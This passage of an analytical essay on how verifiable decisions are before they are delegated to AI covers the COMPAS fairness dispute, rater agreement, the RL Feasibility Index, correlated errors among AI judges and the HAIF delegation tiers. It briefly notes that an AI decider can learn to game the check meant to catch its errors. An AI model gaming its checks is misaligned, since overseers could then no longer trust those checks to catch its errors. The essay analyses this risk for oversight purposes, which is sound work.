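5. Each side knows that others use the concept differently, and defends its own use against theirs.
6. All sides accept the authority of a common model, as many democratic movements do with the French Revolution.
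7. Competition between the different uses plausibly helps to develop the achievement.

The last two conditions are meant to rule out cases where people use one word for two different things and could stop arguing if they noticed. Democracy illustrates the conditions. It can mean primarily that a majority can remove the government, that every citizen has an equal chance of holding office, or that citizens take part in politics at all levels. Two people could agree on how far a country has achieved each of these and still disagree about which country is more democratic.

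Gallie argued that a dispute nobody can settle can be more than a clash of attitudes, because an argument can have force even for people it doesn't convert. A good performance by the fast team may win over a wavering supporter of another team and make its other supporters admit that their team has to improve. If Gallie is right, someone checking a contested decision can still distinguish good reasoning from bad without a standard for the result.

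In 1973 the planning theorists Horst Rittel and Melvin Webber argued that solutions to public planning problems are better or worse, not true or false. Chemists can check whether a proposed structure for a compound is correct, but planners deciding where to build a motorway have no equivalent test, because residents, drivers and shopkeepers judge the result by different standards. Rittel and Webber called these "wicked problems". Hogarth's "wicked learning environments" are a different idea. The typhoid physician worked in one, because the feedback he got was misleading, but his problem wasn't wicked in Rittel and Webber's sense, since each patient either had typhoid or didn't.

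### The dispute over COMPAS

COMPAS is a commercial tool that scores defendants from 1 to 10 on their risk of committing another crime. In its May 2016 investigation *Machine Bias*, the news organization ProPublica reported large racial disparities in the tool's mistakes. The developer, Northpointe, replied that the scores were unbiased.

ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* describes how reporters obtained scores from Broward County, Florida, which uses COMPAS mainly for pretrial release decisions, and matched them with criminal records. The reporters counted a score of 5 or more as "higher risk" and a new arrest within two years as reoffending.

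| Measure | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| False positive rate: share of those not rearrested who had a higher-risk score | 45% (805 of 1,795) | 23% (349 of 1,488) |
| False negative rate: share of those rearrested who had a low score | 28% (532 of 1,901) | 48% (461 of 966) |
| Positive predictive value: share of those with a higher-risk score who were rearrested | 63% (1,369 of 2,174) | 59% (505 of 854) |

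ProPublica relied on the first two rows, in which black defendants fare worse. Northpointe relied on the third, in which the groups are about equal. These measures are easy to mix up. In its reply to Northpointe, ProPublica at one point describes the 45% as a share of black defendants with higher-risk scores, but 37% of those defendants were not rearrested.

Northpointe argued that the disparity in errors resulted naturally from applying an unbiased score to groups with different rearrest rates. ProPublica accepted this but called it "not the whole story". The statistician Andrew Gelman told ProPublica that such a system might be unbiased from the judge's perspective but biased from a defendant's. The judge wants to know what a score implies about the defendant, while a defendant who isn't going to reoffend wants to know the chance of getting a high score anyway.

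#### Why the two standards conflict

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that Northpointe's standard and ProPublica's are generally incompatible when groups reoffend at different rates. The proof is a single identity:

FPR = [p/(1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV)/PPV] × (1 − FNR).

The terms are:

- FPR: the false positive rate
- p: the base rate, meaning the share of the group who reoffend
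- PPV: the positive predictive value
- FNR: the false negative rate

The factor p/(1 − p) is the number of people who reoffend for each person who doesn't. The factor 1 − FNR is the share of reoffenders the tool flags, and (1 − PPV)/PPV is the number of false alarms for each reoffender it flags.

Suppose a tool has a PPV of 0.60 and an FNR of 0.35 in two groups of 3,000 people. In the first group, the base rate is 50%, so 1,500 people reoffend and the tool catches 65% of them, or 975. Those 975 are 60% of everyone with a high score, so there are also 650 false alarms among the 1,500 people who don't reoffend, a false positive rate of 43%. In the second group, the base rate is 40%, so 1,200 people reoffend, the tool catches 780, and there are 520 false alarms among 1,800 people, or 29%. In both groups, 60% of people with a high score reoffend, but people who don't reoffend are 1.5 times as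 likely to get a high score in the first group as in the second.

A court could make the false positive rates equal, but only by giving up equality on one of the other measures.

| What the court keeps equal | PPV (50% group / 40% group) | FNR | FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPV and FNR | 60% / 60% | 35% / 35% | 43% / 29% |
| PPV and FPR | 60% / 60% | 57% / 35% | 29% / 29% |
| FNR and FPR | 69% / 60% | 35% / 35% | 29% / 29% |

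On the Broward County data, Chouldechova estimates that equalizing both PPV and false positive rates would mean missing about 70% of the black defendants who reoffend, up from 28%. She suggests that letting PPV differ may be the best approach in some cases, for example by using different cutoffs for the two groups. But two people with the same score could then be treated differently because of their race, which many would consider unfair.

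The choice affects how long people spend in jail. If a high score meant 30 extra days in jail, then by ProPublica's figures, black defendants who don't reoffend would spend an average of 13.5 extra days there, compared with 7.0 for white defendants who don't reoffend.

#### What more data could settle

Some of the dispute is about facts. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found that a data-processing mistake had raised the two-year reoffending rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. The mistake had little effect on the false positive and false negative rates, but it affected the positive predictive value (PPV). If those two rates stay the same, then by Chouldechova's identity the correction lowers the overall PPV from 61% to about 52%.

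Uneven policing could also distort the base rates, since the data record arrests instead of crimes. Chouldechova cites FBI figures showing that police cleared 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes, so the real difference in reoffending could be smaller than the recorded one, or absent.

A better tool would also make the conflict less serious. If PPV rose to 0.90 in the example, the false positive rates would fall from 43% and 29% to 7% and 5%. A perfect tool would satisfy both standards, but the ratio between the two rates would stay at 1.5 for any imperfect tool with equal PPV and equal FNR.

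As long as the tool is imperfect and the base rates differ, both sides can be right about the numbers. More records would help researchers measure each rate more precisely, but wouldn't show them which one a court should equalize. Chouldechova describes fairness as "a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one".

### Measuring how contested a decision is

A first step is to ask several people to judge the same cases and measure how often they agree. As with the reviews of past hires, the raw figure has to be corrected for chance. Artstein gives an extreme example in which two people search a text for phrases about renaming genes, and these phrases make up about 1% of the text. If each person marks a completely different 1%, they still agree on the other 98%.

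Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*, describes a correction that, unlike the basic version of Cohen's kappa, works with any number of judges and with ratings on a scale. The documentation for *krippendorffsalpha*, a software package, gives the formula as

α = 1 − Dₒ/Dₑ,

where Dₒ is the observed disagreement and Dₑ is the disagreement expected by chance. In the gene example, the two people disagree about 2% of the text. If they had each marked 1% at random, they would disagree about 2 × 0.01 × 0.99 = 1.98% of it. Alpha is therefore 1 − 2/1.98 = −0.01, or no better than chance. Krippendorff's advice, quoted in Statistics How To's *Krippendorff's Alpha Reliability Estimate*, is to require an alpha of at least 0.800, or 0.667 for tentative conclusions.

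A low alpha shows that people disagree but not why. They may lack information, make random errors or hold different standards, and only different standards make a decision contested. *Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of more than 110 works on language data, similarly traces disagreement to the data, the task and the people doing the labelling. It finds that existing models largely leave out the data and the task.

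Researchers can separate these causes by supplying the missing facts and measuring how much disagreement remains. Suppose pairs of reviewers disagree about whether to release a defendant in 40% of cases. Researchers then give them invented but realistic files that also state what each defendant would do if released, and disagreement falls to 15%. Missing facts therefore caused about 25 percentage points of the original disagreement.

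Some of the remaining 15% may be random inconsistency. If reviewers who see the same file months later contradict themselves 6% of the time, two reviewers with identical standards would also disagree about 6% of the time. The share of cases in which two reviewers have lasting differences is then about

(0.15 − 0.06)/(1 − 2 × 0.06) = 10%.

This assumes that random slips are equally likely in every case. The 10% is a more direct measure of contestedness than alpha.

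Researchers can also test whether disagreement shrinks when people discuss their reasons. But discussion can fail to settle even a question of fact, as it did for the forecasters who argued about human extinction, and it can produce agreement for bad reasons, as it did when Kota's models debated. The test is therefore most informative when the facts are already fixed and people give their verdicts privately before and after the discussion.

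### Keeping disagreement in the data

AI developers often train systems on labels from several people, and *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) reports that majority vote is still the dominant way to combine them. This makes sense if the minority has made mistakes, but if the minority is applying a different standard, the majority's standard is adopted without anyone having decided that a vote should settle the question.

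*Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) presents an alternative for detecting toxic online comments. Its system learns to predict how each labeller would rate a new comment. The user then chooses the make-up of a jury, for example six women and six men with a particular mix of races and political views. The system repeatedly draws matching labellers from the data, predicts their ratings and combines those ratings into a verdict. It also shows how the jurors split.

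Gordon and colleagues asked 18 moderators of online communities to design juries of 12, and were able to analyse 16 of the juries. On average, the share of non-White members in these juries was 2.9 times that in the original data. The juries reversed 13.6% of a standard classifier's verdicts, and they tended to do so on comments that people already disagreed about. Pairs of labellers disagreed 46.4% of the time about the comments whose verdicts changed, compared with 37.2% for the rest.

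The 13.6% may overstate the effect of choosing a jury. The jury system also predicted the original labellers' average rating better than the standard classifier did, so some verdicts probably changed because the model was more accurate. A changed verdict is also not necessarily a better one, because that depends on whose standard should apply.

Choosing jurors by demographic group may also be a crude way to represent different standards. *Learning Moral Diversity* (2026) cites evidence that models that use information about labellers often improve by learning each individual's behaviour rather than patterns shared across a demographic group. *Beyond Majority Voting* instead groups labellers by how much they agree with each other.

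Systems that model individuals still predict some people's ratings better than others'. In *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?*, Lowmanstone, Sivakumar and colleagues (2026) tested 15 algorithms on 46 datasets and found larger errors for people who disagreed more with everyone else. Each standard deviation of extra disagreement raised the squared error by 2.5% of the square of the rating range. On a scale from 0 to 100, that adds 250 to the squared error, enough to raise a typical error from 20 points to about 25. The number of ratings a person had given made no significant difference.

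This is a problem for anyone who wants to use such a system to represent minority views, because its predictions are worst for the people whose labels a majority vote already discards. Part of the effect may come from careless labellers, though. Someone who clicks at random often disagrees with others and is impossible to predict, and the disagreement score can't be used to tell that person from a thoughtful dissenter.

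### Checking a decision without an agreed standard

#### Checking the procedure

In 1971 the philosopher John Rawls distinguished three kinds of procedural justice:

- **Perfect:** there is an independent standard for a fair result and a procedure sure to produce it. If several people want equal slices of a cake, whoever cuts it takes the last slice.
- **Imperfect:** there is an independent standard, but no procedure always meets it. A criminal trial should convict only the guilty, and even a careful trial sometimes fails.
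- **Pure:** there is no independent standard, and any result of a fair procedure is fair. Rawls's example is a series of fair bets that people enter freely.

When people disagree about a decision, they may still agree to treat it as a case of pure procedural justice. A hiring panel might never agree on who the best candidate was, but an auditor can check whether it set the criteria in advance, asked everyone the same questions and kept applicants' relatives off the panel. Gordon and colleagues describe jury learning as a form of procedural justice because they make claims about whether the process is correct and don't guarantee fair outcomes. They acknowledge that someone could deliberately choose a biased jury, and recommend publishing the jury's composition.

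A procedural check works only if people accept the procedure. In the COMPAS dispute, one side sees applying the same cutoff to everyone as fair, while the other sees it as the cause of the unfairness. A procedural check also shouldn't replace checking the facts when they are available. If most of the people a court jails are harmless, the court is making mistakes that better evidence might prevent, even if it follows every rule.

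#### Letting an authorized body fix the standard

A legislature could require a risk tool's false positive rates to be equal across groups, for example to within three percentage points. Anyone with the data could then check whether a tool complies. People would still disagree about what counts as correct, but they could argue about it once, in public, when the rule is chosen, rather than over each decision.

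In Gallie's imaginary sport, everyone can acknowledge that the team with the most supporters is "the effective champions", even those who believe another team plays best. Similarly, a losing side can accept a legal standard as binding without accepting it as correct. Raters should therefore describe a decision judged by a disputed standard as checkable against that standard, which they should name, and say who set it.

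When a task is a matter of preference, the authorized body may be a single client. Tomašev and colleagues say that highly subjective tasks typically need a person to specify what they value and give repeated feedback, while objective tasks suit contracts with a simple pass or fail. A client's preferences can be the standard for a logo, but a defendant has no reason to accept a judge's preferences as the standard for a ruling.

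#### Reporting results under several standards

An evaluator can also report the results under each major standard and leave the choice to the reader. Sometimes this shows that the dispute doesn't affect the decision. Suppose a court is comparing three risk tools, each with the same positive predictive value (PPV) in both groups.

| Tool | PPV in both groups | False positive rates (two groups) | False negative rates (two groups) |
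|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 43% / 29% | 35% / 35% |
| B | 70% | 28% / 19% | 35% / 35% |
| C | 60% | 29% / 29% | 57% / 35% |

Tool B has a higher positive predictive value than tool A, fewer false positives in both groups, a smaller gap between the groups' false positive rates and no more false negatives. Northpointe and ProPublica could both prefer B to A, so the decision to replace A with B is easy to check. They might still disagree about A and C, because C equalizes the false positive rates by missing more reoffenders in one group, and the best possible trade-off remains contested. Comparing tools on every standard becomes less useful as the number of standards grows, because one tool is less likely to be at least as good as the other on all of them.

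### If some moral questions have correct answers

Moral realists hold that at least some moral questions have correct answers that don't depend on what anyone thinks. If they are right, some contested decisions have a ground truth, and people disagree about them because some people are mistaken. Persistent disagreement doesn't refute this, since people can also disagree for a long time about facts.

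Gallie discusses a related claim, that rational people who know the same facts will agree about what is morally good. He accepts that everyone agrees on some judgments, such as admiration for self-sacrifice. But people also call someone "a good husband" or "a good patriot", and they may agree that a man was faithful, sober and hard-working but disagree about whether he was a good husband. On this view, some moral decisions are easy to check, but many disputed ones are not.

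If moral realism is true, a legislature's standard could be wrong even if everyone had accepted the procedure that produced it. A majority vote could also be evidence about the right answer. If 11 people each had an independent 60% chance of being right on a yes-or-no moral question, their majority would be right about 75% of the time, but that would fall to about 25% if each had a 40% chance. Nobody could measure how accurate the voters were without already knowing the answers to some disputed moral questions.

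So a correct answer wouldn't by itself make a decision easier to check. This matters most when the decision-maker has better moral judgment than the people checking its work. When GPT-6 Astra disagreed with the physicists' answers, the physicists could recheck their calculations and find the errors. If an AI system disagreed with its supervisors about which fairness standard a court should use, the supervisors could examine its arguments but would have no comparable way to confirm that it was right.

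## Building a single verifiability rating

A company choosing which of a thousand kinds of decision to give an AI system might want one checkability score for each. The largest attempt at something similar is the RL Feasibility Index, from *What Jobs Can AI Learn?* (Tomei and Klein Teeselink, 2026). It covers all 17,951 tasks in a US government database of 894 occupations and estimates how easily developers could use reinforcement learning (RL) to train an AI system to do each one.

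### How the RL Feasibility Index works

A language model reads each task along with the name of the occupation and a scoring guide. It first checks whether the task needs a physical body. If it does, the task scores 0 and the model doesn't rate it any further. In the first version of the index, which used Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash as the rater, 40.7% of tasks scored 0 at this step.

The model scores the remaining tasks from 1 to 10 on eight dimensions, writing a short justification before each score. A higher score always means easier training.

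| Dimension | What it asks | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Verification method | Can a program check the result, or does it take expert judgment? | 4.5 |
| Simulability | Can a computer imitate the setting cheaply? | 5.4 |
| Observability | Is the relevant information available in digital form? | 5.5 |
| Variability | How similar are the cases to each other? | 3.7 |
| Decision depth | How few decisions depend on earlier ones? | 4.4 |
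| Feedback density | How often, and how specifically, does the AI learn how well it is doing? | 4.6 |
| Tool access | Can the AI work through text and code instead of a graphical screen? | 6.1 |
| Output tangibility | Is there a finished product that someone can grade by itself? | 6.4 |

The guide rates verification method from 1, for a task that "requires rare experts who disagree; no inspectable artifact", to 10, for one with a "fully deterministic programmatic check". Feedback density ranges from "rare, delayed, holistic, non-decomposable" to "continuous, immediate, per-step diagnostic".

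The index is the plain average of the eight scores, stretched to run from 0 to 100:

index = (average score − 1)/9 × 100.

A task that averages 5.5 therefore gets 50. An occupation's score is the average of its task scores, weighted by importance. In the first version, data entry keyers scored highest, at 71.0, followed by correspondence clerks and proofreaders at 68.6 each. Dishwashers, stonemasons and floor layers were among the occupations that scored 0.

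### Easy to train is not the same as easy to check

The index covers only training in software, so dishwashing scores 0 even though anyone can see whether a plate is clean. Data entry scores highest. It is easy to train for because developers can create any number of practice forms with known answers. But an employer has no answer key for real forms, so finding one mistyped birth date means going back to the originals, which can take about as long as typing them in.

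The index is closer to Wei's verifier's law, which is about how easily AI learns a task, than to a measure of how easily people notice errors. Only three of the eight dimensions (verification method, feedback density and output tangibility) are mainly about checking. Under the guide, raters also count checking methods that could plausibly exist within five years, whereas someone delegating a decision today needs a check that already works.

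Another problem is that averaging lets high scores on some criteria make up for a low score on another. A task with a 1 for verification method and 10 for everything else would get 87.5, well above the top occupation. Tomei and Klein Teeselink defend equal weights by saying that a perfectly verifiable task that nobody can simulate is no easier to train than a perfectly simulable one that nobody can verify. But this seems to be an argument that training needs both verification and simulation, and a task can get a high average without both.

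Such lopsided scores are probably rare, because the eight dimensions tend to rise and fall together, with tool access the main exception. In the first version, the first principal component (the weighted combination of the scores that captures the most variation) accounts for 65% of the variation.

The same model gave all eight scores in a single response, after first summing up the task as a whole, so its overall impression may have influenced every score, which psychologists call a halo effect. The scores therefore can't establish that checkability is mostly one thing. A task can also be easy to check in one respect and hard in another. Deaths in a drug trial, for example, are easy to record accurately but take years to occur. A safer design would have a different rater score each component without seeing the other scores.

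### How much the scores depend on the rater

A later version of the index uses Gemini 3.8 Flash and compares it with two other AI raters, GPT-5.6 Luna and GLM-5.3. Their task scores correlate at 0.868 to 0.898, and they agree on the gate for 94–95% of tasks.

The gate accounts for much of this correlation. In the first version, it produces about three quarters of the variation in task scores. Two raters who agreed on the gate 95% of the time but gave unrelated scores to the digital tasks would still have scores that correlate at about 0.68. The actual correlations are well above that, so the three raters probably agree fairly well about digital tasks too.

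The table shows how the RL index correlates across occupations with three measures from *GPTs are GPTs* (2023), which rated whether a language model could at least halve the time a task takes. "Alpha" counts tasks that a language model could speed up by itself. "Beta" also gives half credit to tasks that would need extra software, and "gamma" gives them full credit.

| Measure | All tasks | Digital tasks only |
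|---|---|---|
| Alpha (rated by GPT-4) | 0.58 | 0.55 |
| Beta (rated by GPT-4) | 0.91 | 0.38 |
| Gamma (rated by GPT-4) | 0.89 | 0.01 |
| Beta (rated by people) | 0.85 | −0.10 |

For beta and gamma, the two indexes agree mostly on which jobs require physical work. They correlate only weakly among digital tasks, but this doesn't show that either is wrong, because one measures what AI could learn and the other measures what it could already speed up. It does mean that one index can't replace the other when the choice between digital tasks matters.

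Other studies find less agreement between raters. Yin, Vu and Persico (2026), in *How (un)Stable Are LLM Occupational Exposure Scores?*, gave three newer models the tasks and guide from *GPTs are GPTs*. The models agreed on as few as 57% of labels, and average exposure differed by a factor of 3.6. According to Northwestern University's *Should AI Be Measuring AI?*, one model put 3% of occupations at high risk and another put 51%.

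Henseke, Davies and colleagues (2026), in *Nine Raters, One Index*, found that nine models ranked tasks fairly consistently but disagreed about how high the scores should be. Correlations between their rankings ranged from 0.74 to 0.92, but the share of British jobs scoring above 0.5 ranged from under 0.1% to 38%, depending on the model. Yin and colleagues report much less stable rankings. One possible reason for the difference is that Henseke and colleagues rated broad activities, including physical strength and stamina, which every model ranked lowest.

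A new rater can also change what researchers conclude. In the first version of the RL index, better-paid occupations had clearly higher scores after allowing for seniority. That link disappeared with Gemini 3.8 Flash as the rater. The salary data also changed slightly, so the rater may not be the only cause.

This suggests using a verifiability rating to rank decisions before using it to set cutoffs. A rule such as "delegate anything above 7" could cover almost no decisions with one rater's scores and a third of them with another's.

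### Why agreement between AI raters is not accuracy

Henseke and colleagues divide a rating into four parts:

rating = true value + error shared by all raters + error typical of this rater + leftover error.

Averaging over many raters shrinks the last two parts but not the shared error. For example, suppose a check's true robustness is 3 out of 10, and nine raters each score it 2 points too high, plus an independent error of about 1 point. Their average will be close to 5, with a standard error of 0.33, so the rating will look precise even though it is about 2 points too high.

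Henseke and colleagues raised reliability from 0.75 to 0.96 by averaging nine raters. They point out that this figure can't show whether the raters share a bias. Models trained on similar text may have absorbed the same popular beliefs about which work AI can do, and they could easily share beliefs about which work is easy to check.

Shared errors are common when AI models judge cases with known answers. If k judges' errors have an average correlation of ρ, the panel carries about as much information as

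k/(1 + (k − 1)ρ)

independent judges. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The average correlation on the main dataset was 0.39, so the nine judges were worth about 2.2 independent ones. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time. Independent judges with the same accuracy would have been right 99.99% of the time.

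Better models don't necessarily solve this. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on choosing the better of two answers. Each was right 91–93% of the time, but they made the same mistake 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Their three ratings therefore amounted to about 1.4 independent opinions. Adding weaker open models made the panel more independent because their mistakes were different, but a majority vote of the three strong models was still more accurate.

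Raw agreement can also be misleading when most labels are the same. In *GPTs are GPTs*, GPT-4 and human raters agreed on 80.8% of labels for direct exposure, but the correlation between their labels was only 0.22.

Equitable Growth's *Estimating AI exposure is useful for research but cannot yet tell policymakers* notes that nobody can know whether exposure scores are correct, because there is no evidence yet to compare them with. Ratings of checkability are easier to test. A company could time the checks on 50 kinds of decision, plant errors to see how many the checks catch, and compare the results with the AI raters' scores. Hossain and colleagues similarly recommend using a small set of trusted examples to find out how accurate the judges are and which mistakes they share.

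### Mean, minimum or product

Suppose someone scores a decision from 0 to 10 on each component, with 10 the easiest to check. The mean lets a strong component make up for a weak one. The minimum uses the lowest component score as the rating. For the product, we divide each score by 10 and multiply the results together, and here we then multiply by 10 to return to the original scale.

The choice can reverse the order of two decisions. One has five tens and a one, and the other has six sixes.

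| | Five tens and a one | Six sixes |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 8.5 | 6.0 |
| Minimum | 1.0 | 6.0 |
| Product | 1.0 | 0.5 |

The product gives the same order as the mean here, although people might expect it to penalize a single failure more, because six moderate ratings multiply to less than five tens and a one. The product also depends on where the scale starts. If the same ratings ran from 0 to 9 instead of 1 to 10, the first decision would have five nines and a zero, so its product would be zero and the order would reverse, although neither decision had changed. The mean and the minimum each give the same order on both scales.

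Multiplication makes sense when each number is a share of the errors left after the previous step. If reviewers look at 90% of decisions, the records cover 50% of the errors in those, and the reference standard reveals 80% of the errors covered, then the check catches 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 36% of all errors. Scores out of 10 usually aren't shares of this kind.

The illustrative scores below for the four recurring decisions are rough judgments, and another rater could reasonably differ by two or three points.

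| Component | Accept a patch | Hire a candidate | Approve a drug on early data | Release a defendant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of checking | 9 | 5 | 1 | 9 |
| Delay | 8 | 4 | 2 | 7 |
| Reference standard | 7 | 4 | 9 | 5 |
| Overlap | 10 | 2 | 9 | 3 |
| Robustness | 5 | 4 | 8 | 3 |
| Agreement on the standard | 8 | 5 | 6 | 2 |
| **Mean** | 7.8 | 4.0 | 5.8 | 4.8 |
| **Minimum** | 5 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
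| **Product** | 2.02 | 0.03 | 0.08 | 0.06 |

The scores for the drug assume a randomized trial that measures survival. Such a trial is expensive and slow, but deaths are hard to miscount and the control group shows what happens without the drug. A court can check its release decisions within months and at little expense by counting missed appearances, but the count doesn't show whether the people it jailed would have appeared, and a judge can improve the figures by releasing fewer people.

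The patch comes first under all three rules. The drug comes second by the mean and last by the minimum.

### When one failure should sink the score

One way to choose is to imagine raising every component except the weak one to 10 and ask whether the check would then be useful. If so, the other components can make up for the weak one; otherwise, the weak one should keep the overall score low.

By this test, cost and delay can usually be made up for. A regulator with enough money and patience can find out whether a drug extends life. An employer who can't afford to check every hire thoroughly can check a random sample.

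A complete lack of overlap can't be offset in the same way. If a court has never released a certain kind of defendant, faster and cheaper records won't show how those defendants would behave. A check that the decider has learned to game is also useless, however little it costs. Better measurement won't settle a disagreement about the standard either, though the score can rise again if an authorized body sets one.

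Adding more readers can make up for a poor reference standard if their errors are random, but not if they share a bias. A rater should therefore record why the standard scored badly.

This suggests reporting two numbers. The first is the lowest of the scores for reference standard, overlap, robustness and agreement, the four components that determine whether a check is meaningful. The second is the average of the scores for verification cost and feedback delay.

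| Decision | Weakest of the four | Average of cost and delay |
|---|---|---|
| Accept a patch | 5 | 8.5 |
| Hire a candidate | 2 | 4.5 |
| Approve a drug on early data | 6 | 1.5 |
| Release a defendant | 2 | 8.0 |

The overall means for the drug and release decisions differ by only one point, but the two have opposite problems. A better-funded trial would help in checking the drug decision, while more money for record-keeping would do little to help check the court's decision.

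Verification cost or feedback delay can still give a decision a failing score if either exceeds a hard limit. If survival data take five years and developers replace the AI model after one, nobody will learn whether that model decided well before it is replaced. The limit depends on the user, so it works better as a pass-or-fail test that each user sets than as part of a shared score.

The RL index also applies a gate before it averages. Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi (2026), in *Who Counts as Exposed?*, use something closer to a minimum. Their AI raters split each task into two to five parts and label the whole task by its bottleneck, the part that takes most of the time, so a small part that AI can speed up doesn't determine the label. A checkability rating could label a decision in a similar way, but the part that takes longest isn't always the one where errors are hardest to find.

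Some weights have no correct value. Mouchel and colleagues find that whether their index counts more or fewer exposed workers than the 2023 scores depends on how much credit they give tasks that need software nobody has built yet. They say this choice can't be settled with data, and report their results under different weights. How much feedback delay a low verification cost should offset is a similar choice.

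Keeping the components separate may be better than combining them. In *Indexing the Impact of AI within the O*NET System*, Putka, Voss and Lewis (2026) reviewed 19 studies of AI's effect on work for the organization that develops the US occupational database, and recommended a set of potentially 16 separate indices. Someone choosing between a few decisions can read six component scores, but sorting thousands of decisions requires a rule for combining them.

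### What to rate

A rating can apply to a task, a single decision or a class of decisions. Tasks are often too broad for a single rating. Tomei and Klein Teeselink rate each task together with its occupation because the same task can differ between jobs. For example, drafting correspondence is routine for a legal secretary but can involve high-stakes strategy for a chief executive.

The best unit to rate is probably a class of decisions that the same check covers, such as "routine fixes to this program, checked by this test suite". A single decision is usually too narrow, because one outcome is weak evidence and overlap exists only across many cases.

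If a class of decisions is too broad, its average rating can obscure the decisions that are hardest to check. Suppose routine fixes score 9, changes across several files score 6 and security fixes score 1, and they make up 40%, 40% and 20% of a company's patches. The average is 6.2, which looks acceptable even though the company can barely check the security fixes. A rating for a mixed class should give the share of decisions below some threshold as well as the average.

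The entry should also name the AI system, since robustness and overlap both depend on it.

### Ranges instead of single scores

IZA World of Labor's *Workers deserve more honest estimates of AI job risk* (2026), an opinion piece by Yin, argues that researchers should show a range of plausible estimates instead of one number. The same advice applies to a verifiability rating, though the range matters more under some rules for combining scores than others. If the patch's robustness score could be from 3 to 7, its mean score ranges only from 7.5 to 8.2, but its minimum ranges from 3 to 7.

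The minimum also tends to be too low when the scores contain random errors, because the lowest score is often one that an error has pushed down. If the true score for all six components is 6 and each measured score has an independent error with a standard deviation of 1 point, the lowest score will average about 4.7. Adding more components would lower that average further, so minimums based on different numbers of components aren't comparable.

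If nobody has measured a component, its range is 0 to 10. Entering a 5 instead would make an unstudied decision look the same as one that careful study had found moderately checkable. Raters can share a bias, so the true score may lie outside the range of their answers.

### When to rate again

*AI Exposure Scores* (2026) warns that the scores from *GPTs are GPTs* describe what a language model could do in early 2023, and that people who reuse the scores don't always mention this limitation. Mouchel and colleagues note that researchers were still using the scores in 2026, partly because nobody had designed the measurement to be repeated.

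A checkability rating needs updating when the AI system, the check or the mix of cases changes. For example, a new model may find flaws in a test suite that the old one missed, which would lower the suite's robustness even if the tests stay the same. The rating also needs updating when someone introduces a reward for passing the check or finds errors in the reference standard.

If the AI rater has changed too, the new scores aren't directly comparable with the old ones. Yin and colleagues, quoted by Northwestern University, warn that simply rerunning an old guide with a new model introduces bias. Henseke and colleagues found that switching between versions of Google's models changed the rankings about as much as switching between companies' models.

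One solution is to keep a fixed set of old case descriptions and have both raters score them. Suppose the old rater gives these cases an average of 5 and the new one gives them 6. If a company's decisions averaged 5 last year with the old rater and average 6.5 this year with the new one, about 1 point of the increase comes from the rater and 0.5 from a change in checkability. This assumes that the gap between the raters is the same for old and new cases, which the company can test by having the old rater score some of the new cases, if that model is still available.

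## How well a rating could order decisions for delegation

A company that rated how verifiable each kind of decision is could delegate decisions to an AI system starting with the easiest to check. This order would be good if the decisions delegated first were those where people catch errors before they do much harm. But the rating may be a poor guide to how many errors people catch and how soon. Even if it predicts both well, the order may still be bad, because the harm also depends on how many errors the system makes and how serious they are.

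### The HAIF decision matrix

*The Foundations of Computational Management* (2024), an early attempt at such an order, gives managers a scoring sheet for ranking tasks by how easy they are to automate. On one item, a task scores 0 points if nobody can verify its output and 4 if people can verify it completely and objectively. Managers add this score to those for other items, such as the availability of data, so a task with unverifiable output can still rank high.

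Bara (2026), in *HAIF*, replaces the sum with a table. HAIF, the Human–AI Integration Framework, is a set of rules for teams that share work with AI. Before delegating a task, the team rates how well defined it is, how feasible it is to verify the output, how bad an error would be, and how well the AI has done on this type of task so far. The table then gives one of four tiers:

- Tier 1: a person does the work with the AI's help.
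- Tier 2: the AI produces the output, and a person reviews all of it before delivery.
- Tier 3: people check a sample of the output afterwards, starting at 20%.
- Tier 4: the AI works alone within set limits, with periodic audits.

"Restricted" means that the team doesn't use AI for the task.

| Definition of task | Verifiability | AI's record | Mild errors | Moderate errors | Serious errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
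| High | High | Mature | Tier 4 | Tier 3 | Tier 2 |
| High | High | Established | Tier 3 | Tier 2 | Tier 2 |
| High | Medium | Established | Tier 3 | Tier 2 | Tier 1 |
| Medium | Medium | Established | Tier 2 | Tier 2 | Tier 1 |
| Medium | Medium | Emerging | Tier 2 | Tier 1 | Restricted |
| Low definition or low verifiability | | Any | Tier 1 | Tier 1 | Restricted |
| Any | Any | Unproven | Tier 1 (pilot) | Tier 1 (pilot) | Restricted |

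The matrix keeps a task with low verifiability at Tier 1 or below, no matter how good the AI's record is. It also treats the seriousness of errors separately, which seems right. However, its rows cover only 29 of the 36 combinations that the first three columns allow. For example, there is no entry for a well-defined task with medium verifiability and a mature AI record.

A task needs at least 3 work cycles to be promoted to Tier 2, 5 more to reach Tier 3 and another 8 to reach Tier 4, for a total of at least 32 weeks if the team works in two-week cycles. A task is demoted immediately after a critical error, and any team member can trigger the demotion.

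These rules depend on the errors the team finds. If the AI gets 5% of one task wrong and reviewers catch 80% of the errors, the team sees an error rate of 4%. It sees the same rate on a task where the AI is wrong 20% of the time and reviewers catch 20% of the errors. The rules also don't use feedback delay, so a task could pass through all 16 cycles before any of its five-year outcomes appeared. Bara describes the thresholds as estimates that need calibration and says a full empirical evaluation remains to be done.

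### Splitting a task until each part can be checked

A delegator can also change a task to suit the available checks, rather than rating it as it stands. Tomašev and colleagues call their version of this contract-first decomposition. The delegator hands over a task only if its result can be verified precisely. If the result is too subjective, costly or complex to verify, the delegator keeps splitting the task until every part can be verified by a check such as a unit test or a formal proof. The contract for each part specifies the check and the penalty for failing it.

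Splitting a decision into parts works when checking the parts also establishes that the whole is right. In a formal proof, the theorem holds if every step follows from earlier ones, so Axiom's AI agents could divide the work between them. An employer could split hiring into confirming qualifications, scoring a test and calling referees, and could check each of these. But someone would still have to decide how to weigh the results, and that step is as hard to check as before.

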